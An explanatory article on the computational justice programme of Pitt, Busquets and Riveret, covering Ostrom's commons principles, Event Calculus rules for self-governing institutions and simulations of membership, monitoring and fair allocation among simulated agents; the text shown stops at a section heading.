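# Computational justice in open systems: the proposal of Jeremy Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Régis Riveret

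## The problem of sharing without a controller, and the five kinds of justice proposed

Computational justice is a research programme on the border between computer science and the social sciences. Its proponents turn concepts of justice from philosophy, law and economics into rules that software can apply, mostly to divide a scarce resource among many independent parties. Jeremy Pitt, Dídac Busquets and Régis Riveret set out the case for it at length in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (2013). All three then worked in the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering at Imperial College London, where Pitt is now Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organising Systems, according to the college's *Lab Members* page. *AI & Society* published the article online on 24 December 2013 and in print in 2015, so citations give either year. The three had already presented the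 programme in September 2013 at a conference in Philadelphia, in the tutorial *Formal Models of Social Processes*.

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret claim that a system whose members share resources and write their own rules for sharing them needs five kinds of justice built into those rules: natural, distributive, retributive, procedural and interactional. They call these kinds "qualifiers" of justice, and argue that they depend on one another, so a designer must provide for all five. They offer a logical model in support, along with simulations of natural, distributive and retributive justice.

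### Sharing with nobody in charge

Pitt and colleagues study open systems, a term they take from Carl Hewitt, who in 1986 applied it to collections of autonomous agents with different origins. An agent here is any program, device or person that makes its own decisions. A designer can assume little more than that the agents can communicate in a common language. There may be no central controller or shared goal, and any agent may ignore the rules.

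Many open systems run on pooled resources. In a desktop grid, computer owners lend each other idle processor time. In a sensor network, the scarce resource is battery power. Ideally, all the sensors stop working at about the same time with little charge left, because a network that loses them one by one keeps producing reports that get worse.

The easiest example to follow is a group of ten homes with solar panels or small wind turbines, each producing too much power at some hours and too little at others. In *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, Pitt and Diaconescu suggest that such homes could even out these swings by pooling what they generate. The real case in the 2013 article is the German town of Schönau, whose residents produce power and manage it through a company they own. Each home in such a pool has a provision (what it puts in), a demand (what it asks for), an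 allocation (what the group grants it) and an appropriation (what it actually takes). A home's appropriation can differ from its allocation because the group's decision does not physically control what the home takes.

Suppose the ten homes share a battery holding 20 kilowatt-hours for the evening, and each could use 3. An even split gives everyone 2. A home that draws 3 instead gains 1 kilowatt-hour, while the other nine lose about a ninth of a kilowatt-hour each. If every home works this out and tries to draw 3, the first six to switch on get 3 each, the seventh gets 2 and the last three get nothing. Those three then have little reason to put power into the battery the next day.

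The biologist Garrett Hardin described this pattern in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons: people with access to a shared resource deplete it in the short term, though none of them wants that in the long term. The usual remedies are to put a government or other central body in charge, or to privatise the resource. Pitt and Diaconescu write that neither is available to the engineers of open computing systems. This is clearly true for devices that form a network on the fly, but less clearly so for the ten homes, since a power company could run the battery for them. The case for self-rule there depends more on whose interests the equipment serves. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014) objects that existing smart meters are centrally controlled and do not belong to the households they monitor. It proposes meters that would request power on the household's behalf and swap time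 slots with the neighbours' meters.

### Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, found that the tragedy often fails to happen. She studied common-pool resources, meaning shared stocks from which it is hard to exclude people and in which whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Irrigators, fishers and foresters in many places had kept such stocks going, sometimes for generations, by agreeing on rules and policing the rules themselves. Other communities had made rules too and lost the resource anyway. No particular rule separated the survivors from the failures, so Ostrom looked for more general regularities, and in 1990 she proposed eight design principles:

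1. Boundaries: it is clear who belongs and what the pool contains.
2. Congruence: the rules for putting in and taking out fit local conditions and each other.
3. Participation: those whom the rules affect help to make and change them.
4. Monitoring: the members, or monitors who answer to them, check compliance.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and grow with the offence.
6. Conflict resolution: members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
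7. Autonomy: outside authorities leave the members free to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: small institutions sit inside larger ones.

This does not refute Hardin. In *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) tell their students that one will observe the tragedy of the commons under some conditions, though it is "far from inevitable".

Pitt and colleagues go further and call the principles "essential and determinate conditions" for a self-governing institution. They cite as corroboration a review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. The review supports Ostrom, but "essential" is too strong a word for most of her eight principles. It scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. It also coded 77 cases, and for every principle the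 cases that fitted it outnumbered those that did not by at least two to one. There were still many exceptions to some principles. Of the 27 cases in which members could take part in changing the rules, 7 failed, and of the 22 in which they could not, 6 succeeded. The fit was much closer for monitors who answer to the users (35 cases for, 3 against) and for benefits in proportion to contributions (20 for, 2 against).

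### Six features of the systems

Pitt and colleagues survey six applications: desktop grids, cloud computing, sensor networks, local electricity grids, the British mobile phone service Giffgaff, and Wikipedia. They find six features, besides openness, that all of these applications share.

*Self-determination* means that, with no controller, the homes must decide both how much power each gets and the rules for deciding it. *Expectation of error* means that somebody will eventually break those rules, not necessarily out of greed. A meter may be faulty, or a home with a sick child may have to overdraw. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret therefore distinguish accident, necessity and malice. *Enforcement* means that the homes must be made to follow the decisions. If a home can ignore both its allocation and its penalty, the ten homes' rules work no better than allocating power at random.

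An *economy of scarcity* here means one with enough resources to keep everyone satisfied in the long run, but never enough to meet every demand at once. The ten homes cannot all run their ovens at six o'clock, but each can get a satisfactory share over a month. *Endogenous resources* are those the members supply themselves. Administering the rules uses up the same pool, so each check on a neighbour's meter takes power that nobody can then cook with. *No full disclosure* means that no agent can inspect another's internal state. The homes can find out what a neighbour draws if they spend power on monitoring, but not how much it needed, and a newcomer deciding whether to invest in the pool cannot tell how reliable the members are.

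### Five kinds of justice

Each of the five kinds of justice has competing definitions, and Pitt and colleagues choose the ones they can use. In British law, *natural justice* means hearing both sides and letting nobody judge their own case. They mention that sense but prefer one from human-rights principles, under which people have a right to take part in the decisions that affect them and to get information about those decisions. For the ten homes, this means membership and votes. But the preferred definition leaves out the rule against judging one's own case, which would apply if the homes appointed one of themselves to run the allocation, because that home also draws from the battery.

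*Distributive justice* concerns who gets what, and on what grounds. Economists have standard tests for a division, such as Pareto efficiency (nobody could gain without somebody else losing) and envy-freeness (nobody would rather have another's share). Pitt, Busquets and Riveret think that these tests may serve badly in the long term under scarcity, and that members need to agree on their own fairness norms. For example, the scramble for the battery that left three homes with nothing is Pareto efficient, since those three could gain only at the expense of the other seven. A rota under which three different homes go short each night would fail envy-freeness every night, even if the shares evened out over the month.

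*Retributive justice* covers the response to a breach, including penalties in proportion to the offence, different treatment for different sorts of error, appeals, and some chance of redemption. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret also include making good a victim's loss, which they call restorative justice. *Procedural justice* concerns whether the rules and procedures are fit for purpose, in their fairness, their transparency and the resources they use. *Interactional justice* concerns the conduct of whoever is in charge. It comprises interpersonal justice, which measures how well they treat the people under them, and informational justice, which measures how well they explain which procedures they used and why the shares came out as they did.

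The table sets the five kinds against the features and against Ostrom's principles, with an illustrative question for the ten homes.

| Kind of justice | A question for the ten homes | Feature it answers | Ostrom's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Does each home have a say in who joins and which rules apply? | Self-determination | 1 and 3 |
| Distributive | On what grounds does a home get its share? | Economy of scarcity | 2, with the rule chosen through 3 |
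| Retributive | What happens to a home that overdraws, and can it appeal? | Expectation of error; enforcement | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Procedural | Do the rules suit present conditions, and are they worth the power they use? | Endogenous resources | 2 |
| Interactional | Does whoever runs the battery treat the homes well and explain the decisions? | No full disclosure | 3, through the satisfaction that members express when they vote |

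The table has no row for principles 7 and 8, which Pitt and colleagues set aside by assuming a single system and no external interference. These assumptions fit poorly with their own example, in which the people of Schönau had to demand a change in the law before they could own their part of the grid. Pitt and Mertzani treat the two principles as a separate problem of how much self-rule an institution keeps when it is part of a larger one.

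### Why the kinds depend on one another

If a home overdraws, the others can fine it only under a penalty rule. By Ostrom's third principle, the members choose that rule themselves, so punishment depends on participation. If the penalty is expulsion, the electorate changes, and the next vote on how to divide the power may go differently. More frequent meter checks catch more overdrawing but leave less in the battery to divide. If the division ignores who has cheated, cheats do as well as anyone else. Pitt and colleagues report that their simulations led them to see the kinds of justice as connected. They had set out to implement Ostrom's principles, and each successive experiment revealed influences from kinds of justice it was not about.

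Research on human commons has changed in a similar way. Cox and colleagues tested the principles one at a time, but *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016) examines 69 cases to find which combinations of principles lead to success.

Natural, distributive and retributive justice supply the working rules of the pool, while procedural and interactional justice are used to evaluate them. Procedural justice concerns whether the rules still suit the conditions and justify the resources needed to run them. A sharing rule that the homes wrote in July may be a bad one in December, even if everybody has followed it. For interactional justice, the rules are judged by the members' own experience. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret want votes to reflect how satisfied members are. They think no measure of utility fully captures that satisfaction, and they even call for a computational theory of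 emotion. Two homes might each get 2 kilowatt-hours, one with an explanation and the other with a curt refusal, and vote differently the next time the rules come up.

### How far the argument reaches

So far, Pitt and colleagues have argued by matching each troublesome feature to a kind of justice that addresses it. This is a good reason to think that justice is a useful vocabulary for designers. Someone who works through the questions in the table will probably remember to provide for appeals, or to account for the resources that monitoring uses, when they might otherwise have forgotten. But the matching gives no reason to think that a system needs all five kinds of justice to last, or that having all five is enough.

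Some of the matches are also loose. The lack of full disclosure is a problem largely because members can hide things, such as their true needs, from the group. But informational justice, as Pitt, Busquets and Riveret define it, concerns what those in charge tell the members. Good explanations would help a newcomer decide whether to join, but they would not reveal whether the home at number four really needed its 3 units. And when the authors turn from the features to Ostrom's principles, they use the interpersonal half of interactional justice, so the same label means different things in the two mappings.

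*Contributive Justice and Self-Actualizing Systems* (Technology and Society, 2023) adds another kind, taken from the philosopher Michael Sandel. Contributive justice holds when everyone has an opportunity to contribute meaningfully to decisions and to useful work. It overlaps with natural justice in covering decisions, but it also covers work. A home with no solar panels might have a vote and a fair share of the power and still have no way to contribute to useful work.

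Pitt and colleagues raise three doubts about their proposal. The first is whether their six features are the right ones, which they say would take a more systematic classification of open systems to settle. Their examples support this doubt. Giffgaff's subscribers earn points for helping with sales and customer service, which is very different from running a network with no controller. Pitt and colleagues call Wikipedia unique because its users, not its owner, determine the roles. Scarcity also hardly applies to an encyclopedia, since reading an article does not use it up. The resources needed to run the rules are a serious concern for sensors, whose batteries drain mainly through communication, but presumably a minor one for ten homes with panels on the roof.

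They also ask whether justice is the right concept at all, given that Ostrom and T. K. Ahn had identified trust as the "glue" between social capital (roughly, the relationships and norms that help people cooperate) and the solving of collective problems. Cox and colleagues give this some support, since they read Ostrom's principles mainly as explaining when trust and reciprocity can grow. If so, cooperation among people depends largely on trust, and fair rules are one way of earning it. This is less clear for software, because a program with no capacity for trust would gain from fair rules only what the rules directly enforce. The meters in the IEEE Technology and Society Magazine article have a crude substitute for trust, in that each counts the favours it has done and received when swapping time slots. That alone might get ten homes some way towards a tolerable division.

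The remaining doubt is about relying on Ostrom. The authors explain that they faced an engineering problem, asked how people solve it, and found one answer in her work, without ruling out others. They had already drawn on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher for an account of fair shares. Pitt and Diaconescu explain that this was necessary because a designer can't rely on software components with no concept of fairness to choose fair rules, whereas a designer might assume that people who take part in making the rules will choose ones they find fair.

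Pitt and colleagues add that a theory may lose something when it is formalised, and that engineering constraints may add something to it. Monitoring is a good example of such an addition. Cox and colleagues describe a Peruvian irrigation system in which the farmers water one section of land at a time, so each can see what the others are doing and checking takes almost no extra effort. The ten homes cannot see each other's sockets, and every check uses energy from the battery.

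## Writing the rules in a logic that a computer can run

Before a program can apply Ostrom's principles, somebody has to state exactly which rules the members may change, who may change them, and what counts as a change. Ostrom supplies much of this structure herself. She describes an institution as a set of working rules on three levels:

- *Operational-choice rules* cover the daily business of the pool: putting in, allocating, taking out, monitoring and admitting members. For the ten homes that share a battery, "everyone gets an equal share tonight" is an operational rule.
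- *Collective-choice rules* cover how the members choose and adapt the operational rules, enforce them and settle disputes. The homes might change the sharing rule by majority vote.
- *Constitutional-choice rules* determine who is eligible to decide on the collective-choice rules. A rule that tenants as well as owners may help to set the voting procedure would belong here.

In *Coordination, Conventions and the Self-organisation of Sustainable Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis give two reasons why the nesting matters. People change the rules on one level while the rules on the level above stay fixed. The higher rules are also harder to change than the lower ones, so members can form stable expectations of each other. For example, the homes could switch from equal shares to shares by need in December without reconsidering who votes.

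### Changing the rules while the system runs

Pitt and colleagues take their method for changing rules from Alexander Artikis, a computer scientist at the Demokritos research centre in Athens. In *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, Artikis (2010) describes a framework that lets agents change a procedure while carrying it out. In his example, six members share a processor and a chair decides whose turn it is. Any member may propose a change to the turn-taking rules, and if another member objects, the matter goes to a vote. A member may also propose a change to the rules of that vote, which can lead to a vote one level higher. Separate rules govern movement between levels, including who can propose a change and who can vote on it. Only the rules of the top level cannot change.

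Artikis calls each part of the rules that the members may change a *degree of freedom*. The turn-taking rules have three degrees of freedom, with four ways to pick the next user (at random or by order of request, for instance), three limits on consecutive turns (3, 6 or 9), and two policies on what the user may do with the processor. Choosing one value for each gives a complete version of the rules, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions. Artikis rules out three versions as inconsistent, so no member can validly propose them. These versions favour members who ask for a particular kind of use, but then let those members do anything with the processor.

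He also works through a run in which two of the six members want the chair to pick users at random, since they would probably get the processor sooner that way. Changing the turn-taking rules takes a 75% majority, so the two first propose, one level up, to lower the threshold to a simple majority. This passes by five votes to one. One of them then proposes random selection. The framework forbids this proposal because it would make the system perform worse, so the proposer is sanctioned and loses its vote. But the proposal still counts, and it passes by three votes to two. Under the old threshold it would have failed even if the proposer had kept its vote, since four out of six is only 67%. The chair then gives the processor to the other member of the pair.

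Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, match this stack of procedures to Ostrom's levels of rules. Her operational rules are the bottom procedure, her collective-choice rules are the procedure that can change it, and her constitutional rules are the procedure above that. They also simplify the framework, in which Artikis measures how far apart two versions of the rules are so that a designer can forbid large changes in one step. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis treat all versions as equally far apart and let the members move from any one to any other.

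### The parts of the institution

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret define a self-organising electronic institution at time *t* as a list of four things:

IC = ⟨A, C, R, L⟩

*A* is the set of all agents. *C* is the set of action situations, the settings where agents act or decide under particular rules, such as the evening's allocation or the vote on how to allocate. *R* is the relation that specifies which action situations are nested inside others. *L* is the rule specification, including every version of the rules the members could adopt.

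Each action situation in turn has three parts:

C*ᵢ* = ⟨M, l, ε⟩

*M* is the set of members, *l* is the version of the rules now in force, and *ε* is the local environment, which contains physical and institutional facts. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret call physical facts, such as how much power is in the battery, "brute" facts. Institutional facts, such as number 7 being a member with an allocation of 2 kilowatt-hours, are true only because somebody with the right role has made them so. Number 7 can change physical facts by switching on an oven, but doing so cannot raise its allocation.

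Each rule is a function that takes inputs and returns an output. The admissions rule takes an applicant and an admission method, and returns yes or no. A rule one level up takes the members' votes and a method of counting them, and returns the admission method. The rules are nested in the sense that the output of the upper rule is an input to the lower one.

The rules on membership show how fast the number of versions grows. There are two admission methods: either anyone who meets stated qualifications gets in, or the gatekeeper (the member who handles applications) decides at its own discretion. There are also two methods of expulsion, a vote of the members or the discretion of the monitor (the member who deals with breaches). The remaining degrees of freedom are who serves as gatekeeper and who serves as monitor. In a cluster of *n* members, there are *n* candidates for the first role and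 *n* − 1 for the second, because nobody may hold both. The number of versions is

2 × 2 × *n* × (*n* − 1) = 4*n*² − 4*n*

which is 360 for ten homes and 39,600 for a hundred. Other choices multiply the total further. Pitt and colleagues also count as degrees of freedom the methods of allocating, counting votes and resolving disputes, the frequency of monitoring, and the level of sanction that leads to expulsion. The 2013 article does not have the agents search all the versions for the best one. They vote separately on who fills the roles and on which methods to use.

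### Events, facts and powers

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret write the rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It derives what is true at each time from a record of events and a set of rules about their effects. A typical rule has this form:

*Action* initiates *fact = value* at time *T*, if *conditions* hold

A fact keeps its value until an event changes it, so the rules need to cover only the changes. Suppose an eleventh home applies to join at time 5 and the gatekeeper sends a message admitting it at time 7. The admission takes effect if the home has applied, the sender is the gatekeeper and, where the cluster admits by qualification, the home qualifies. The home is then a member until somebody validly expels it. If home number 3, which is not the gatekeeper, sends the same message, nothing changes.

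The choice of rule is also a fact that events can change. Pitt and colleagues give a short record in which the head opens a vote on the allocation method, two members vote for rationing, and the head closes the vote and declares the result. The declaration changes the value of "allocation method" from "queue" to "ration", as an admission changes an applicant's membership from false to true. A program can then apply the new rule without anyone changing the program's code.

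An act usually changes an institutional fact only if the agent performing it has institutionalised power, the capacity that goes with a role to make something officially the case. This power is separate from permission. In the 2013 article, the monitor has the power to expel any member, but has permission only if that member is already under sanction and, where the cluster expels by vote, the vote has gone against them. If the monitor expels a member without permission, the expulsion still takes effect, even though the monitor has broken the rules. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret suggest that a richer model could let the expelled member appeal and let the members remove the monitor, but they did not include either in the experiment.

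A designer can instead make the safeguard a condition of the power itself, as Pitt and colleagues do for votes in the *Axiomatisation* rules. When a cluster expels members by vote under these rules, an expulsion without a vote in favour has no effect, so number 7 remains a member. This protects number 7 better as long as everyone can see whether a valid vote took place. But it does not by itself make the attempt an offence, so a designer who wants to punish monitors for trying also needs a rule about permission.

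Permission can also exist without power. In Artikis's example, a member whose request for the processor is still pending may send another. The chair ignores it, but the member isn't penalised for asking. A sanction can also take a power away. In the *Axiomatisation* rules, a member loses the power to request resources after a first offence. Its requests then have no effect until the head restores that power, though it can still physically take from the pool. The head can reset the sanction but not the count of offences, and a second offence can lead to expulsion.

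### Round 21

Pitt and colleagues print part of the log from one of their simulated games, in which agents pool a resource and then take from it. The agents in the extract are the head, *h*, and two ordinary members, *p* and *g*. Amounts are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1610 | *p* asks for 0.404 |
| 1622 | *g* asks for 0.932 |
| 1631 | *h* allocates 0.404 to *p* |
| 1646 | *h* allocates 0.409 to *g* |
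| 1670 | *g* discloses that it got 0.278 |
| 1675 | *h* checks *p* and finds that it took 0.535 |
| 1677 | *g* reports a breach of the rule on taking |
| 1678 | *h* ends the round |

Under the rules, no agent may take more than its allocation. Agent *p* was allocated everything it asked for and took 0.131 more. Agent *g* was allocated less than half of what it asked for, and the pool ran out 0.131 short of that when *g* came to collect. An agent has the power to report a breach if it belongs to the cluster and has received less than its allocation, so *g*'s report at 1677 is valid.

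Pitt and colleagues then query the program for the actions that the head, *h*, has the power to perform at time 1679. It returns two: increasing the frequency of monitoring and sanctioning *p*.

These two powers seem to rest on different events. In its report, *g* identifies the broken rule but not who broke it, which is enough to justify more monitoring. The case against *p* must come from the check at 1675, where the amount taken exceeds the amount allocated. If the head had checked some other agent instead, *g* would have been just as short and could still have reported it, but presumably nobody could have sanctioned *p*. The sanction does not depend on the fact that *p*'s excess almost exactly matches *g*'s shortfall, or on why *p* took too much. Nothing in this extract would let *h* tell accident or necessity from malice. The head is also only empowered to sanction *p*, and may decide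 not to.

### What the derivation establishes

The main strength of the method, as the round 21 query shows, is that anyone with the log and the rules can work out who held which powers at any moment and check whether each allocation, vote or sanction followed the procedure. If *p* complained that the head had no right to punish it, the members could settle the question by rerunning the query. They would still have to trust the log, because the query would give the same answer even if the meter reading of 0.535 were wrong.

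A query about one record reveals little about other records. Artikis wrote his 2010 framework in a different language, C+, largely for this reason. The C+ software can check every state that the rules allow, and he used it to prove, for example, that no agent is ever both obliged and forbidden to propose a change. It can become slow on large systems, however. His Event Calculus program, written in the programming language Prolog, processes long records efficiently but cannot produce such proofs. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret also run their Event Calculus rules in Prolog. Their query shows that *h* could sanction *p* in round 21, but it does not prove that the rules never let a head sanction an innocent agent.

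Pitt, Busquets and Riveret's rule on taking allows an agent to take exactly its allocation, but they describe the monitoring function as catching a cheat when the amount taken is "larger than or equal to" the allocation. This is probably a wording mistake. If it were copied into the program, though, an honest agent that took exactly its share would count as a cheat, and the logic would derive the consequences without flagging an error.

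For the same reason, the logic cannot show that the rules are fair. A rule that gave the head the whole battery every night would be just as easy to write and run. The logic also does not predict whether agents will obey the rules. That depends on how they behave, which has to be assumed in the simulations. Pitt and colleagues stress that their experiments concern artificial societies and do not model human societies from real data.

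The formal work also covers the five kinds of justice only in part. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret write out rules for membership, monitoring and sanctions, and allocation, which cover parts of natural, retributive and distributive justice. For procedural and interactional justice, they point only to "rudimentary" stand-ins, such as a score for how satisfied each agent is, and say they have barely begun to formalise either.

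They also leave constitutional rules for later work, although they expect larger systems to need them. This leaves the position of head largely unexamined. In the *Axiomatisation* rules, the head opens and closes votes, declares the results, allocates the resource and imposes sanctions. It is obliged to declare the result that the votes support, but Pitt and colleagues hold the role fixed and leave out the procedure for filling it. The ten homes could therefore vote on how to share the battery and who should be monitor, but the model has no rules for choosing or removing the home that acts as head.

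## Simulations of membership, punishment and allocation

Pitt and colleagues gave simulated agents simple habits and had them play a sharing game over many rounds, to test whether a shared pool lasts under Pitt and colleagues' rules. The 2013 article summarises three such experiments, on membership, punishment and allocation, which Pitt published with various colleagues in 2011 and 2012. The agents' habits explain a good part of the results.

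### Elected gatekeepers and monitors

The membership experiment, which concerns natural justice, uses the linear public goods game, a standard way to study free riding. Each of *n* members has 1 unit and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. Member *i* then receives

*uᵢ* = (*a*/*n*) Σ*r* + *b*(1 − *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the member's own contribution, Σ*r* is the sum of all contributions, *a* is the value of a unit in the fund and *b* is the value of a unit kept. The game is a dilemma when *a* is greater than *b* but *a*/*n* is less than *b*.

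With five members, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, each member receives 2 if all contribute everything and 1 if all keep everything. But a free-rider among four full contributors receives (2/5 × 4) + 1 = 2.6, while the other four receive 1.6 each. A member gets back only 0.4 for each unit it contributes, so a purely selfish one contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

Pitt and colleagues added a rule that every member must contribute at least the cluster's average from the previous round. The members elect the gatekeeper and the monitor, and vote on the methods of admission and expulsion depending on the cluster's size and how well its members comply.

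In the 2011 version, Pitt and colleagues used 22 agents and three clusters, with a target of six members per cluster. Agents left and returned at intervals. At the start of a run, every agent had the same probability of obeying the rule, between 0.2 and 0.6. The researchers averaged ten runs of 160 rounds for each starting probability. Even when agents started at 0.2, clusters eventually formed in which compliance approached 1.0. In a typical run that started at 0.5, every agent present had joined a cluster by about round 100. From around the time expulsions stopped, members kept switching the method of expulsion as the headcount changed, although they had almost no one left to expel.

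Each agent's probability of obeying the rule was bound to end up near 0 or 1, because Pitt and colleagues programmed the agents to copy the majority. If most members of a cluster obeyed the rule in a round, each member's probability moved 5% of the way towards 1. Otherwise it fell by 5%. An agent at 0.2 would therefore go to 0.24 or 0.19, and it would pass 0.9 after 41 rounds if the majority complied in every round. Under the contribution rule, agents that comply give a random amount between the last average and 1, so the average keeps climbing when everyone complies.

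Pitt and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to behave like the majority, since in a compliant cluster an agent loses more by being expelled than it gains by cheating. That may be true of the payoffs, but the agents never compare payoffs, so they would copy the majority even if it left them worse off.

The control runs, in which agents still copied the majority but there were no elected roles, are more informative. Each run ended in either full compliance or full non-compliance. Runs that started at 0.5 or 0.6 were about equally likely to end either way, and those that started lower reached full compliance much less often. So the elected roles did tip clusters towards compliance. Presumably, when the monitor expels rule-breakers, the remaining members are more likely to have a compliant majority, which everyone then copies.

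Pitt and colleagues define natural justice in terms of taking part in decisions, but the controls in the 2011 paper do not isolate the effect of participation. The paper compares clusters that have elected gatekeepers and monitors with clusters that have neither. A gatekeeper and a monitor appointed by an outsider might have done just as well.

The printed description also contains a mistake. According to both papers, an agent complies when a random number between 0 and 1 is *greater* than its probability of compliance, so an agent with a probability of 0.9 would comply in only one round out of ten. The mistake is almost certainly in the text and not in the program. If the program used the printed condition, a compliant majority would push the probabilities up, which would make the agents comply less, and clusters would hover around one half, but in the experiment they went to 1.0.

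### Monitoring that uses up the pool

In the public goods game, everyone can see what the others contribute, nobody can take more than their share, and monitoring uses no resources. Pitt and colleagues considered these assumptions unrealistic and devised a second game for their work on retributive justice. The log of round 21 comes from this second game.

In each round, an agent generates some of the resource but needs more than it generates. It contributes to the pool, makes a demand, receives an allocation and takes from the pool. It ends the round with what it took plus whatever it held back. The rules require it to contribute everything it generated, demand no more than it needs and take no more than its allocation. An agent can break any of these rules, but the monitors can catch only over-taking, because no other agent can see what it generated or needed.

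The head divides the pool by rationing. Everyone gets an equal share, and anything beyond what an agent asked for goes to those who are still short. If three homes ask for 1, 2 and 5 kilowatt-hours from a pool of 6, each starts with 2, and the first home's spare kilowatt-hour then goes to the third. The resources used for monitoring come out of the pool before this division. After a reported breach, the head may increase the number of checks per round up to a maximum, and after enough rounds without a reported breach, it may reduce the number.

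Without the maximum, if cheating was frequent enough, the agents kept increasing the checks until monitoring used up the whole pool, leaving nothing to allocate. Even with a maximum, heavy monitoring could use more resources than it saved, and stronger sanctions did not necessarily help when most agents already complied. Pitt and colleagues conclude that over-strict policing can ruin such a system as easily as cheating can.

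Some invented numbers for the ten homes with the shared battery make this plausible. Suppose that checking one meter takes 0.2 kilowatt-hours. Checking all ten then uses 2 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of the battery, while a home that draws 3 kilowatt-hours instead of 2 gains only 1. The homes would do better to tolerate occasional cheating unless nightly checks deterred at least two such homes.

Pitt and colleagues call this work preliminary, and the 2013 article gives no figures for it. The article assigns each agent a fixed probability of holding back some of what it generated, but no probability of taking too much, which is the only offence the monitors can detect. Readers therefore cannot tell how much cheating it took to make the monitoring escalate out of control.

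The best settings varied with the population, and Pitt and colleagues infer from this that the members should choose the policing rules themselves. The experiment only partly supports this inference. A single fixed setting would clearly suit some populations badly. But when the members adjusted the monitoring themselves, they needed a maximum to stop them from spending everything on it, and in these runs that maximum was fixed in advance.

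### Rescher's seven canons

Rationing takes no account of past behaviour. For the allocation experiment, Pitt and colleagues replaced it with a method based on Nicholas Rescher's *Distributive Justice* (1966). Rescher collected seven principles, which he called canons, that various thinkers had treated as the sole or main basis of a fair share. He argued that none was adequate alone and that a just division should respect people's legitimate claims. This requires working out which claims are legitimate in a given setting, how to combine them, and what to do when they conflict.

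The program turns six of the canons into eight ways of ranking the agents. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, list them as follows:

| Canon | What the program measures | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allocation; how often the agent has received anything; satisfaction | Lowest, on each of the three |
| Need | Average demand | Lowest |
| Productive contribution | Average amount put into the pool | Highest |
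| Effort and sacrifice | Rounds spent in the cluster | Highest |
| Socially useful services | Rounds served as head | Highest |
| Supply and demand | Rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | Highest |
| Ability, merit or achievement | Not used | – |

The rankings are combined by a Borda count, a voting method in which a ballot awards points by position. Each ranking counts as one ballot, and with three agents first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. Pitt and Mertzani work through an example with three canons, which here rank three homes:

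| | Home A | Home B | Home C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Canon 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Canon 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The program also multiplies each canon's points by a weight. If all three weights are one third, the scores are about 1.7, 2 and 2.3, and the order stays the same. Home C comes first, although only one canon ranks it first, because none ranks it last. The head then goes down the list and grants each demand in full until the pool is empty. If each home asks for 3 kilowatt-hours and there are 6 to share, C and B get 3 each and A gets nothing.

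After the round, the homes vote on the weights. Each home ranks the canons by how many points they gave it, then awards its own points by rank, splitting them between canons that tie. Home A gives canon 1 three points and the others 1.5 each. Home B gives the three canons 1, 3 and 2 points, and home C gives them 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The totals are 5.5, 6 and 6.5, with an average of 6, so canon 1 loses weight, canon 2 keeps the same weight and canon 3 gains weight.

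This vote disadvantages A, the home that has just gone without power, because it reduces the weight of canon 1, the only canon that ranked A first. A can move up the following night only through the equality measures, on which receiving nothing improves its position.

### Uneven rounds and an even total

Pitt and colleagues tested this method on mixed populations of compliant and non-compliant agents. They compared it with rationing and with a version in which the canons' weights never changed. Only the version with all the canons and weights set by the agents themselves produced a cluster that lasted and benefited the compliant agents. When there were several clusters to choose from, compliant agents preferred the one that used this version.

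It was also the fairest of the three by the Gini index, which Pitt and colleagues calculated from each agent's total allocation divided by its total demand. Single rounds were often quite unequal, but the inequalities largely cancelled out across rounds. In a talk on this work, Pitt said that any one allocation could be "very unfair" but that a series of them was very fair.

For example, three homes each ask for 3 kilowatt-hours a night, and there are 6 to share. Each night, two homes get their full request and one gets nothing, which gives a Gini index of 0.33. If a different home goes without each night, then after three nights every home has received 6 of the 9 kilowatt-hours it asked for, and the index for the three-night totals is 0.

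A simple rota would achieve the same, with no canons or votes. Three of the eight measures move agents up the list when they have been getting little, so the method promotes the equality that the index measures. This only partly explains the result, because the version with fixed weights used the same eight measures and came out less equal. But a low cumulative index is roughly what one would expect from the design, and Pitt and colleagues chose the index themselves.

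An independent test casts further doubt on the Gini index. Ospina and Sánchez (2025), in *A Computational Justice Model for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Ad Hoc Networks*, used a modified version of the method in a different game, in which the resource grows back if agents respect their allocations and shrinks if they do not. When every agent complied, the canons had a Gini index of 0.0029 after 2,500 rounds, which is less fair by this measure than random allocation (0.0013) or equal shares (0).

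The canons did much better on satisfaction, which averaged 0.98 out of 1, against about 0.5 for both random and equal allocation. Part of that gap comes from how the model defines satisfaction, which puts rationing at a disadvantage because satisfaction rises only when an agent's allocation covers its whole demand. The original definition by Pitt and colleagues is harsher on partial shares, since an agent that gets nine tenths of its demand loses as much satisfaction as one that gets nothing. Agents whose satisfaction stays too low for several rounds leave the cluster permanently. If the ten homes each wanted 3 kilowatt-hours and got 2 every night, all ten would eventually leave. With a queue, six homes a night would get their 3 kilowatt-hours and be satisfied.

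Real households, however, might well prefer a steady 2 to a gamble between 3 and nothing. Pitt and Diaconescu concede something close to this when they write that a person may prefer a stable but somewhat unfair arrangement to a perfectly fair one that keeps changing, even if the changes even out for everyone in the long run.

### False demands

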